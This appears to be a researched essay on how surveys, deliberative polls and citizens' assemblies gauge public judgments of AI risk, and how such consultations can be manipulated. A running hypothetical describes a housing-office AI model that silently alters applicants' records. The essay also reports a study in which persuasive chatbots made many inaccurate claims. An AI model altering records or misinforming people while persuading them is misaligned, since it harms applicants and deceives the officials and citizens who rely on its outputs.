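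People's comparisons between risks may be more reliable than their absolute estimates. Between the institute's first survey and the follow-up, the estimates fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, but the median for extinction from AI only rose from 40% to 50% of the median for extinction from any cause. The insurance underwriters showed the same pattern. A survey could therefore help a council decide which AI risk to work on first, even if it is useless for deciding how much to spend.

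Frequencies can make small risks easier to understand, provided the denominator stays the same. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends them for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. A larger X means a smaller risk, but it is easy to mistake for a larger one. The housing panel could be told that the model altered records in 30 of every 10,000 test runs, and be given every other error rate per 10,000 as well. People see "5 in 100" as riskier than "1 in 20", so any choice of denominator affects how large a risk seems, but using the same one throughout at least presents every risk in the same way.

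Frequencies work less well for extinction. A resident can picture 10,000 applications and 30 altered records, but there is only one humanity, so a "1 in 30 million" chance of extinction expresses a degree of confidence. Restating it as a frequency, such as one destroyed world out of 30 million, can make it seem as if someone had counted actual cases.

Asking people the same question again in a different format shows how stable their answers are. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people forecasting questions in one format and, several surveys later, the same questions in another. In one format, people gave the probability that a quantity would fall within a given range, and in the other they gave the quantity that matched a given probability. A survey about AI could similarly ask how likely an event is by 2050,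 and later ask by which year it will be 10% likely. Someone who answers 10% to the first question and 2090 to the second has no stable estimate. Matching answers would not prove that the estimate is right.

A survey can also ask for a whole range of outcomes instead of a single number. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled what participants saw, so that each question had a correct answer. They found that lay people could be highly accurate when they drew the entire distribution on a screen. This suggests that people can report what they have learned well, but the participants had seen the relevant information, and there is no sample of futures with advanced AI to show people.

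Asking people to answer in words instead of numbers mostly hides the problem. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* found in 2024 that about a third of Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. When Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) asked whether AI presented a risk of extinction within 20 years, 25% said yes. The shorter period may explain the lower figure, but "a risk" should be easier to agree to than "moderately likely". We can't tell whether the two groups disagreed, because "moderately likely" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

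When different methods give different answers, it is most honest to report all of them. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause ranged from 5% to 1 in 15 million, depending on how they were asked. Karger suggested that anyone using such forecasts in a model should add extra uncertainty to account for the method of asking. A range that wide will rarely help anyone choose a policy, but publishing only one end of it would let whoever wrote the question decide the result.

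### As safe as flying

Surveys of acceptable risk try to measure how much danger people would tolerate, which is partly a question about values. Very small probabilities make these surveys difficult too. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, forecasters' estimates put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that standard, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day.

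Airline crashes kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many is 600,000. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament lead to almost the same total. Subtracting their 0.38% for extinction from their 2.13% for any AI catastrophe leaves 1.75% for catastrophes short of extinction. If each of those kills exactly a tenth of humanity, or 0.8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

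0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 0.8 billion ≈ 44 million.

Over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, just over 3,900 times the airlines' toll. The AI experts' medians of 3% and 12% give a ratio of nearly 28,000, close to the 30,000 that Noetel reports for experts.

About two-thirds of the superforecasters' total comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, the kind of estimate that might change with the question format. If all their estimates fell as far as the graduates' did, the expected toll would be about one death a year, and AI would look far safer than flying. The 4,000 figure depends on superforecasters not changing their answers that much, though they almost certainly would not.

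The comparison with daily plane crashes is also a little misleading. Noetel describes the risk as one that Australians "currently face", but the forecasts are mostly about future systems. They describe a large chance that nobody dies in a catastrophe and a small chance that hundreds of millions or billions do. Dividing by 75 turns this into a steady yearly toll. Catastrophic potential strongly affects lay judgments of risk, so many people would probably consider the real forecast worse than the steady toll.

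Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents were endorsing the comparison with aviation rather than a specific probability. Matching the airlines' death toll would allow 11,250 deaths over 75 years, which is equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 71,000 for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. But only half of the respondents said they would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, about 700 times higher, in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample must have asked for aviation's safety standards but not refused the 1% risk.

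These people did not necessarily contradict themselves, because the second question offered enormous benefits and the first apparently offered none. But they can't have meant 1 in 71,000 as a fixed limit. They more likely took "as safe as flying" to mean very safe, with independent inspectors and an investigation after every crash. In the same survey, nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. 80% also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That is strong support for caution, but it doesn't show what risk they would ultimately accept, because 0.5% is still about 350 times the aviation level.

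Aviation has more than one safety number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US design rule under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Noetel uses airlines' actual rate of one death per 30 million passenger flights. The comparison between AI and flying also depends on the unit. The superforecasters' estimates imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,500 for each person alive, while someone who takes four flights a year has about a 1 in 7.5 million chance of dying on one of them. For that person, AI is about 550 times as dangerous as flying, rather than 4,000 times.

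The UK's nuclear rules lead to yet another verdict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they treat a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The superforecasters' 1 in 13,500 would fall between these limits, just below the unacceptable level, although regulators usually apply stricter limits to accidents that could kill many people at once. The AI experts' medians imply about 1 in 1,900, which would be unacceptable.

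In Saeri and colleagues' survey, AI risk specialists put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for five of the 24 kinds of risk, even with practical precautions. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar comparison, telling the University of Queensland (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as "intolerable". They would clearly treat a 10% chance of a million deaths that way. But the specialists' definition of a catastrophe also included purely financial losses, which limits on the risk of death don't cover.

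The council would learn more by asking the housing panel about a concrete trade-off. It could tell the residents how much faster the model handles applications, and ask whether they would accept 30 altered records per 10,000 applications, then 10, then 3. Half of the residents should start at 3 instead, to show how much the starting point affects the answers. Nearly everyone would agree that the model should be as reliable as a bank, so asking that would not help the council decide where to set the limit.

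### People who cannot be asked

Many of the people whom AI might harm in 2100 have not been born, so surveys and councils cannot include them. Living people who answer for them have to guess what those future people will want as well as what will happen to them.

Economists usually handle distant effects by discounting, which gives a harm less weight the later it happens. With a yearly discount rate r, a harm t years away has a weight of

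1 ÷ (1 + r)^t.

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a death in 75 years counts about 11% as much as a death today, and at 1% it counts about 47% as much. There are good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and future generations may be richer, but discounting lives is much harder to defend. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments simply because they are later. Even those who agree with him often accept a small rate to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit.

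Attempts to measure the public's discount rate run into the same difficulty as questions about extinction. In 1994, Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The typical respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving about 45 in 100 years, which implies a discount rate of nearly 4%. Shane Frederick showed in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) that other ways of asking gave very different results. When he asked people directly to compare a death next year with a death in 100 years, most called them equally bad. People choosing between programmes may have doubted that the distant lives would be saved, or expected medicine to save them anyway. The 4% would then partly reflect their forecasts rather than how much they care about future generations.

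The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues in Japan developed Future Design, which asks some participants to speak and negotiate as members of a later generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Each group of three people represented one generation, and the groups took turns choosing between a larger payment and one about a quarter smaller. Taking the larger payment reduced what later groups could earn. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had been told to represent future generations.

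*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2019) describes how the town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method for real planning. Residents worked in four small groups on policies for the town up to 2060. Two groups spoke as present-day residents, and the other two imagined themselves living in 2060. The present-day groups mostly wanted to fix current problems, while the 2060 groups were more willing to propose difficult long-term projects. When the groups met in pairs to agree on a joint list, more than half of the proposals they chose came from the 2060 groups.

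In the laboratory, a change that was very easy to make had a large effect, but the task was unusually simple. Later groups obviously wanted more money, so their spokesperson couldn't misunderstand them, whereas the people of 2060 may want things that nobody in Yahaba thought of. The spokespeople also knew what the researchers expected of them, and some may have played the part without changing their minds. The Yahaba exercise involved four groups in one town, and nobody can yet ask the town's future residents whether the role-players represented them well.

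Playing a role doesn't give people new information about the future either. Someone who speaks as a resident of 2060 may care more about what happens then, but is no better at estimating how likely it is. The method works especially badly for extinction, because anyone who imagines living in 2060 has already assumed that humanity survives until then. It is better suited to slower harms that people would live through. The council could ask four of its 24 panel members to speak as residents of 2046, when the housing office might have relied on AI models for 20 years. They might well ask whether anyone in the office could still process an application without a model.

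## What deliberation changes in lay judgments

Survey respondents usually take a few seconds to answer a question about AI, and many have never discussed the subject with anyone. A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have learned about a subject and discussed it. A random sample fills in a questionnaire, spends a day or a weekend being briefed, talking in small groups and questioning experts, then fills in the same questionnaire again. According to Colorado Politics (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first deliberative poll in the United Kingdom in 1994.

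### The steps, and what each one corrects

If the city council wanted to poll several hundred residents about the housing model in this way, the organisers would start by drawing names at random, because the people who come to an open meeting mostly care about the subject already. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people can still decline. For a 2022 poll on AI in public services, Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people from the population register, and 207 took part. The supplement to the study, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), shows that the participants had fairly typical incomes and a normal balance of men and women, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn.

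Participants answer the first questionnaire before reading anything, so it records what they think without help. It often includes factual questions, and repeating them at the end shows whether participants learned anything.

Participants then get a briefing with the main facts and the best arguments for and against each proposal. Most people know little about the subject and may have heard only one side of it. Organisers usually ask a committee whose members disagree with one another to check the briefing for balance.

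Next, the organisers assign people to small groups at random, so that they meet others they wouldn't normally talk to. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the online platform that Stanford University's polls use. A group typically has 5 to 12 members, and an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds before calling on the next person in the queue. The software also prompts people who have stayed quiet. These features make it harder for a few confident speakers to take over.

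Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The answers can fill gaps in the briefing or correct a mistaken belief the group formed during discussion. But people are unlikely to ask about a danger the briefing left out.

Everyone then answers the questionnaire again, alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or reach a verdict, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

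Opinions can also change because of something in the news, or because answering a question once makes people think about it. The organisers therefore give both questionnaires to a control group that doesn't deliberate, and subtract its change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

If support for the housing model rose from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 47% among controls who had only seen a reassuring news story, deliberation would account for 8 points rather than 15. This holds only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without deliberation. Random assignment makes that likely, but less so if many more people drop out of one group than the other.

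### Power plants in Texas

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers on how to meet future demand, an early trial of the method on a technical subject. The options included new fossil-fuel plants, wind and solar power, and helping customers use less electricity. A 2003 report for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory averaged the results. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the share willing to pay more for energy efficiency from 43% to 73%.

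In the first polls, most participants initially named renewables as the option to pursue first. By the end, far fewer did, and support for efficiency had grown greatly. Participants had apparently learned what each option cost and how much power it could supply. The companies later invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009. The polls probably helped, although nobody can say how much.

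Customers could not inspect a power grid, just as the residents cannot inspect an AI model. But engineers could tell customers fairly accurately what each option would cost, and they would see the result on their monthly bills. A briefing on AI's long-term risks could not offer estimates that reliable, and participants might never find out whether they had chosen well.

### An assembly that writes its own answers

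A deliberative poll measures opinions on questions that the organisers wrote. A citizens' assembly has similar stages of learning and discussion, but its members write recommendations and vote on them. A council can act on these recommendations, but the format makes it harder to measure how members' opinions changed.

Snohomish County, Washington, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. The organisers mailed 15,000 letters and randomly selected a representative group from those who replied. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work in May, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members. If 40 did start, more than a quarter left, and those who stayed may have been the most interested.

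Members received $500 each for three weekends. They heard from experts, studied a list of AI tools the county already used and acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get through to an AI phone operator. They then voted anonymously by phone. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 passed. Members wanted county staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails, and they wanted people rather than AI to make all final decisions. They also asked for an independent board to oversee the county's AI systems.

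An 80% threshold favours proposals that few members oppose. With 29 members voting, six opponents can block any proposal. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, rather than to replace whole departments, got 79%, which would be 23 votes out of 29, one short of passing. One member, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything". She could have held that view to the end without it appearing in the 35 recommendations, although the final report also listed proposals with more than 50% support.

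Moralez changed her mind about some things and came to see that AI could help with services such as translation. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had begun to consider its social effects and whether it was fair to people. Both accounts of learning are believable, but they come from only two people, and KNKX's reporter had also addressed the assembly.

The members did not need to understand how AI models work to ask useful questions about them. In Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to them, says they asked who would be accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit or benefit, and whether the people affected would ever know. Housing applicants with altered records would want to know that too. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate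 above 15% in an audit, while others thought 5% was more appropriate. Where to set that limit is a question of values, which the members were well able to debate.

The assembly had less control over its subject. None of the speakers were county employees, and some members wondered why they couldn't question the people they were writing policy for. Others wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators kept steering them back to what the county controlled, so those members wrote their own recommendations, which appeared as an appendix.

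### What changed in the AI polls

The Norwegian poll has the cleanest design. It took place in two rounds, in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked about three uses of AI: choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, deciding where refugees should settle, and granting parole. Both groups spent a day reading, talking and questioning experts, the treatment group about AI and the control group about carbon capture and storage.

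The averages below are on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Carbon group before | Carbon group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Support for each use rose by 0.8 to 1 point after subtracting the control group's change. On parole, where a mistake could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous, people went from slightly against to slightly in favour. That is a large effect for five hours online, but it came from only 118 people who discussed AI and 89 who did not. The poll also measured knowledge by asking people how much they thought they knew, so those who felt better informed may not have been.

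A larger exercise found much smaller changes. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of discussion about how AI chatbots should behave. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from about 50% to 54% in the United States. These changes are not adjusted for the control group.

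Chang and colleagues did make that subtraction, for 36 questions about specific proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation clearly had some effect, but most average answers stayed roughly the same. In the United States, only four of the 36 changed significantly.

The clearest changes concerned privacy. Compared with the controls, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became less willing to let a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, but more willing to allow it if the user knew and could delete the history. They seem to have learned to distinguish two cases that had seemed much the same, since a general shift for or against AI would have moved both answers in the same direction.

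Dropout makes the 2023 results less certain. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% completed the process, compared with 74% of the control group. In Germany the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, so the people willing to spend a weekend deliberating may have been somewhat different from the rest.

Participants did learn some facts. After a weekend devoted to chatbots, the share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50%, though half still did not know. Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 for about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of around 1,000. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, to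 ask before remembering users' preferences. These participants also found hallucinations and other technical points hard to understand.

Two polls followed in the autumn of 2025. The October poll covered proposals in Colorado's AI law, which applies to algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas like jobs, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports samples of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The margin of error on a single percentage is about 7 points for 202 people and 14 points for 52. It would be about 20 points for a panel of 24, so the housing panel could give the council reasons and recommendations, but not a reliable measure of opinion in the city.

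In November 2025, the Industry-Wide Forum asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Its partners included Meta, Microsoft and the AI company Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if agents had safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action first. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Approval is a sensible safeguard against mistakes that users can see, but it would do little about the housing model, because an official could approve a decision without noticing that the model had altered the record behind it.

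### An evening about extinction

A Harvard event in March 2026 directly addressed the most extreme AI risk, but it lacked most of the safeguards of a deliberative poll. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

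About 180 people chose to attend, and 89 of them answered both questionnaires. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded when estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before raised their estimate, and none lowered it. This group also became considerably more confident. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

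All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end people with less background tended to give higher ones than people with more. If newcomers had only been catching up on arguments the others already knew, they should have finished close to the others. They may instead have been hearing a strong case for the first time without knowing the usual replies. Kestin and Soares did not follow up with the audience, so the effect may have worn off within a week.

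The study had no control group and no opposing expert, so nobody knows what the same audience would have said after hearing an equally persuasive sceptic. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The study is good evidence that an hour can change what people say about extinction, but it cannot show whether their estimates became more accurate.

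### Learning, persuasion or pressure

People may change their opinions after deliberation because they learned something, were steered by the briefing, or went along with their group. The Norwegian control group makes it unlikely that people became more positive about AI just because they enjoyed a day of discussion. But everyone in the AI group got the briefing, the discussion and the experts, so the poll can't show which of them mattered.

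Some evidence suggests that information changes people's opinions more than discussion does. In 2003 the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer described a citizens' jury of 12 people on the future of a dirt road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were visiting the site and hearing evidence, before formal discussions began. If that is typical, whoever writes the briefing has a great deal of influence, even without meaning to slant it.

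Knowledge of AI and support for it tend to go together outside deliberative polls too, but the link is hard to interpret. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) reports on a Norwegian survey of citizens, elected politicians and public administrators. The administrators said they knew the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it, but AI might also make their work easier, which could explain their support.

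Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of learning in a different way, by checking whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. They compared every pair of participants before and after, and calculated a rank correlation known as Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose three residents rate the housing model 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings become 4, 5 and 6, their order is unchanged and τ is 1. If the ratings become 6, 4 and 5, only one of the three pairs keeps its order and τ is −1/3. The final spread is the same in both cases, but the residents may have just drifted towards the middle in the first, while they seem to have rethought their positions in the second.

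Deliberation clearly reshuffled people's opinions. In the 2023 chatbot forum, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 93% of the questions. In a 2022 forum on virtual worlds, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, it was lower on 97%.

Reshuffling does not rule out group pressure, however. If one group starts with ratings of 2, 8 and 8, another starts with 1, 3 and 5, and everyone adopts their own group's average, the person who started at 2 ends at 6 and the person who started at 5 ends at 3. Their order has reversed without either of them considering an argument. A better test would compare people within each group.

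Goyal and colleagues also had software rate 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups at an earlier poll of 617 people at US colleges. When a group's members spoke up more for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move further in favour, even among people who had not spoken about it. The link was stronger in groups that backed up their statements with examples and reasons, but not in groups that raised more new points. This is moderately good evidence that arguments persuaded people, because the quality of the reasons should not have mattered if people were only following the majority. However, nobody assigned groups to argue well or badly, and groups that give better reasons may differ in other ways.

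An experiment could separate the explanations more directly. The council could give some residents only the briefing and others the briefing and a discussion, and vary which side's case came first. If the order changed the final answers, then the residents' views depended partly on how the council presented the evidence.

### When groups go to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often moves members of a group further in the direction they already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. If most of them start out worried about AI, most of the arguments they hear will be reasons to worry. People also want the others to think well of them, and agreement makes them more confident.

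Sunstein tested the idea in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They had people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and people from conservative Colorado Springs meet separately to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People within each group also came to agree more with one another.

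Fishkin replies that deliberative polls remove the conditions that cause this polarisation. Organisers mix participants at random, give them arguments from both sides, moderate the discussion and never ask for a group verdict. In 2022 he, Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, which included 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme. The finding fits his explanation, but the polls all had these features, so it does not show which of them prevented polarisation.

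In a Finnish experiment, Kim Strandberg and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of moderation by having groups of like-minded people discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, while groups with a facilitator and discussion rules did not. Moderation therefore seems to help even when a group is one-sided.

Other research is divided on whether deliberation increases polarisation. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of eighty papers, about half of which found an increase and half a decrease. In their own data, the control groups' opinions consistently converged, while the participants' sometimes converged and sometimes spread out. More disagreement is not necessarily a bad result, since people may have discovered that they had different reasons for what looked like the same opinion.

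Random mixing protects a group only if the population contains enough people on each side. In the Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If organisers drew groups of ten at random from that population, about one in five would contain at most one person who was not concerned. In those groups, the briefing and the experts would have to supply nearly all the arguments on the other side, and the moderator would have to make sure the group took them seriously.

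### From chatbots to catastrophes

Neither these deliberative polls nor the Snohomish assembly focused on catastrophic or long-term AI risk. They dealt with welfare meetings, parole, chatbot behavior, AI agents' permissions and county offices. The projects in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* concern generative AI, AI agents and the integrity of information. Another assembly, described in Tech Policy Press's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, discussed face recognition and who should be responsible when AI causes harm.

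The Program for Public Consultation (2024) came closer with a survey whose briefing mentioned fears that attackers could use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons, but respondents did not deliberate as a group. There are proposals for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

Some of the results should carry over to AI risks the public cannot directly perceive. Ordinary people don't need to have seen a harm to follow a technical briefing, question experts sensibly, distinguish between versions of a policy that sound alike, or argue about how much error is too much.

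The direction of the changes is a much less reliable guide. People in the Norwegian poll became more favourable to AI after learning about concrete uses with visible benefits, while the Harvard audience became more worried after hearing about a danger that nobody has experienced. Both groups' views shifted in the direction the new information supported. A council could not conclude from the Norwegian result that residents would view the housing model more favourably after learning about its altered records.

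Participants also have less of their own to contribute when the harm is remote. Many people in Snohomish County had dealt with automated phone calls, and nearly everyone in the assembly hated them, regardless of what the experts said. But nobody has lived in a city that can no longer overrule its AI models, so people judging that risk have to rely more on the briefing. This makes the balance of the text and the choice of experts more important.

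A balanced briefing is also harder to write when experts disagree about the basic facts. Months of debate in the 2022 tournament did not settle whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was nearer the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a weekend of discussion among lay people is very unlikely to settle it. If the lay participants' estimates moved towards one figure, that would mostly show which side they found more convincing.

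Deliberation could still show what people would want done about such a risk. Organisers could tell a random half of the groups to assume a 3% chance and the other half to assume 0.38%, then ask all of them which safeguards they would accept and what they would give up for them. Comparing the answers would show how much the public's preferences depend on the disputed number, without asking anyone to estimate it.

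## How consultation can be manipulated

The Queensland jurors changed their minds mostly while hearing evidence, and the Harvard audience moved towards the main speaker's view. Neither event was dishonest, but both suggest how much a dishonest organiser could achieve by controlling what people hear. Organisers also choose the question, the participants and the way of counting answers, and outsiders can interfere with some of these choices.

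Imperceptible risks make manipulation easier because participants can't check what they hear against their own experience. The residents on the housing panel can test in an afternoon whether the company's model is fast, but they have to take the company's word that the model never alters records. If that claim is false, they may not find out for years, if ever.

### Advocacy and manipulation

Most attempts to influence a consultation are legitimate. A tenants' union may write a template letter for its members, drive them to the hearing and choose its most moving speakers. Manipulation works by deceiving people, either about the facts or about who is speaking. One test is whether the method would still work if the council knew about it. A council that knew about the template would still learn that a thousand members cared enough to send the letter, but it would disregard a thousand letters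 sent in the names of people who never saw them.

Hidden funding is harder to classify as manipulation. Who funds an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, but people who can't check the argument have to judge it partly by its source. Concealing the source therefore does more damage when people can't perceive the risk themselves.

### Who pays and who sets the question

If the council asks residents only which safeguards the housing model needs, they have no chance to say that the office shouldn't use it at all. The result would then favour the company even if every later stage were fair.

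Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots shows how a company-backed consultation can have a narrow scope without any deception. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists six topics from it, including how human-like a chatbot should be and what sources it should use. All six concern how chatbots behave rather than whether companies should build more capable models. Meta had a good reason to ask about things it could change, just as Snohomish County's facilitators kept their assembly to matters the county controlled. But a company could present sensible answers about how chatbots should behave as public approval of its wider plans, and it also decides whether to act on those answers.

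The forum had real safeguards against misreporting, but they did not affect the choice of subject. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses vetted briefings and competing experts. The published results included a control group and showed that most opinions had hardly moved, a finding a company would be unlikely to advertise. Outside researchers have also had access to the data, including Hewitt and colleagues, who had other funders.

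An independent committee could add its own questions, and the sponsor could promise in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation. But companies may not pay for a forum whose agenda they don't control, and they have backed some of the largest deliberations on AI so far.

### Recruiting the people who agree

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles rejected rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. Items on its agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a consultant named Matt Klink had hired a company called CiviClick to generate the opposition. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted over half a million people from its own database of advocates.

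The response rate was about 4%. Even if every email was genuine, the board learned nothing about the other 96%, or about the millions of residents whom CiviClick never contacted. The people with most to gain from the rules couldn't have organised a reply, because nobody knows whether theirs would be one of the roughly 2,500 premature deaths that the agency estimated the rules would prevent. The cost is easier to find out, since anyone can look up the price of a new heater.

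The usual defence is to draw participants at random and publish how many declined. This takes time and money, and it doesn't fully solve the problem because most of the people drawn may decline, as they did in the Norwegian poll.

### Writing the briefing

Britain's consultations on nuclear power show that a briefing can give participants too little information or risk steering them. In 2007 the High Court in London ruled that the government's first consultation on new nuclear power stations was unlawful, partly because it had given people too little information about costs and waste. The government consulted again later that year. In 2008 the market-research industry's standards board found that the firm that ran the public meetings had broken its code, because some of the material risked leading participants towards a particular answer.

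A briefing can also mislead people without saying anything false. The company could truthfully tell the housing panel that its model kept accurate records in 99.7% of test runs, and a tenants' union could reply that the same rate would mean thirty altered records a year. The company could also leave the subject out, and the experiment with the car diagram suggests that residents wouldn't notice.

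Organisers can have people with opposing views check the draft, and can also publish it before the event so that outsiders can object. This adds weeks. Each side will also push for the facts that support its position, so the compromise may be too vague to help anyone.

### When a chatbot does the briefing

A council might let residents put their questions to a chatbot instead of handing them a booklet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such conversations can move opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

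A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a percentage point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

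The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded people, but a larger share of those claims tended to be wrong. Under the instruction to use facts, the accurate share of claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive methods:

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
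| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average setup and between six and seven in the most persuasive setup.

The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. An organiser who only wanted a convincing chatbot could therefore misinform people by accident.

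The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with an AI model in everyday life. A consultation removes that obstacle, since its participants have set aside a day to listen. AI has also become more persuasive relative to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

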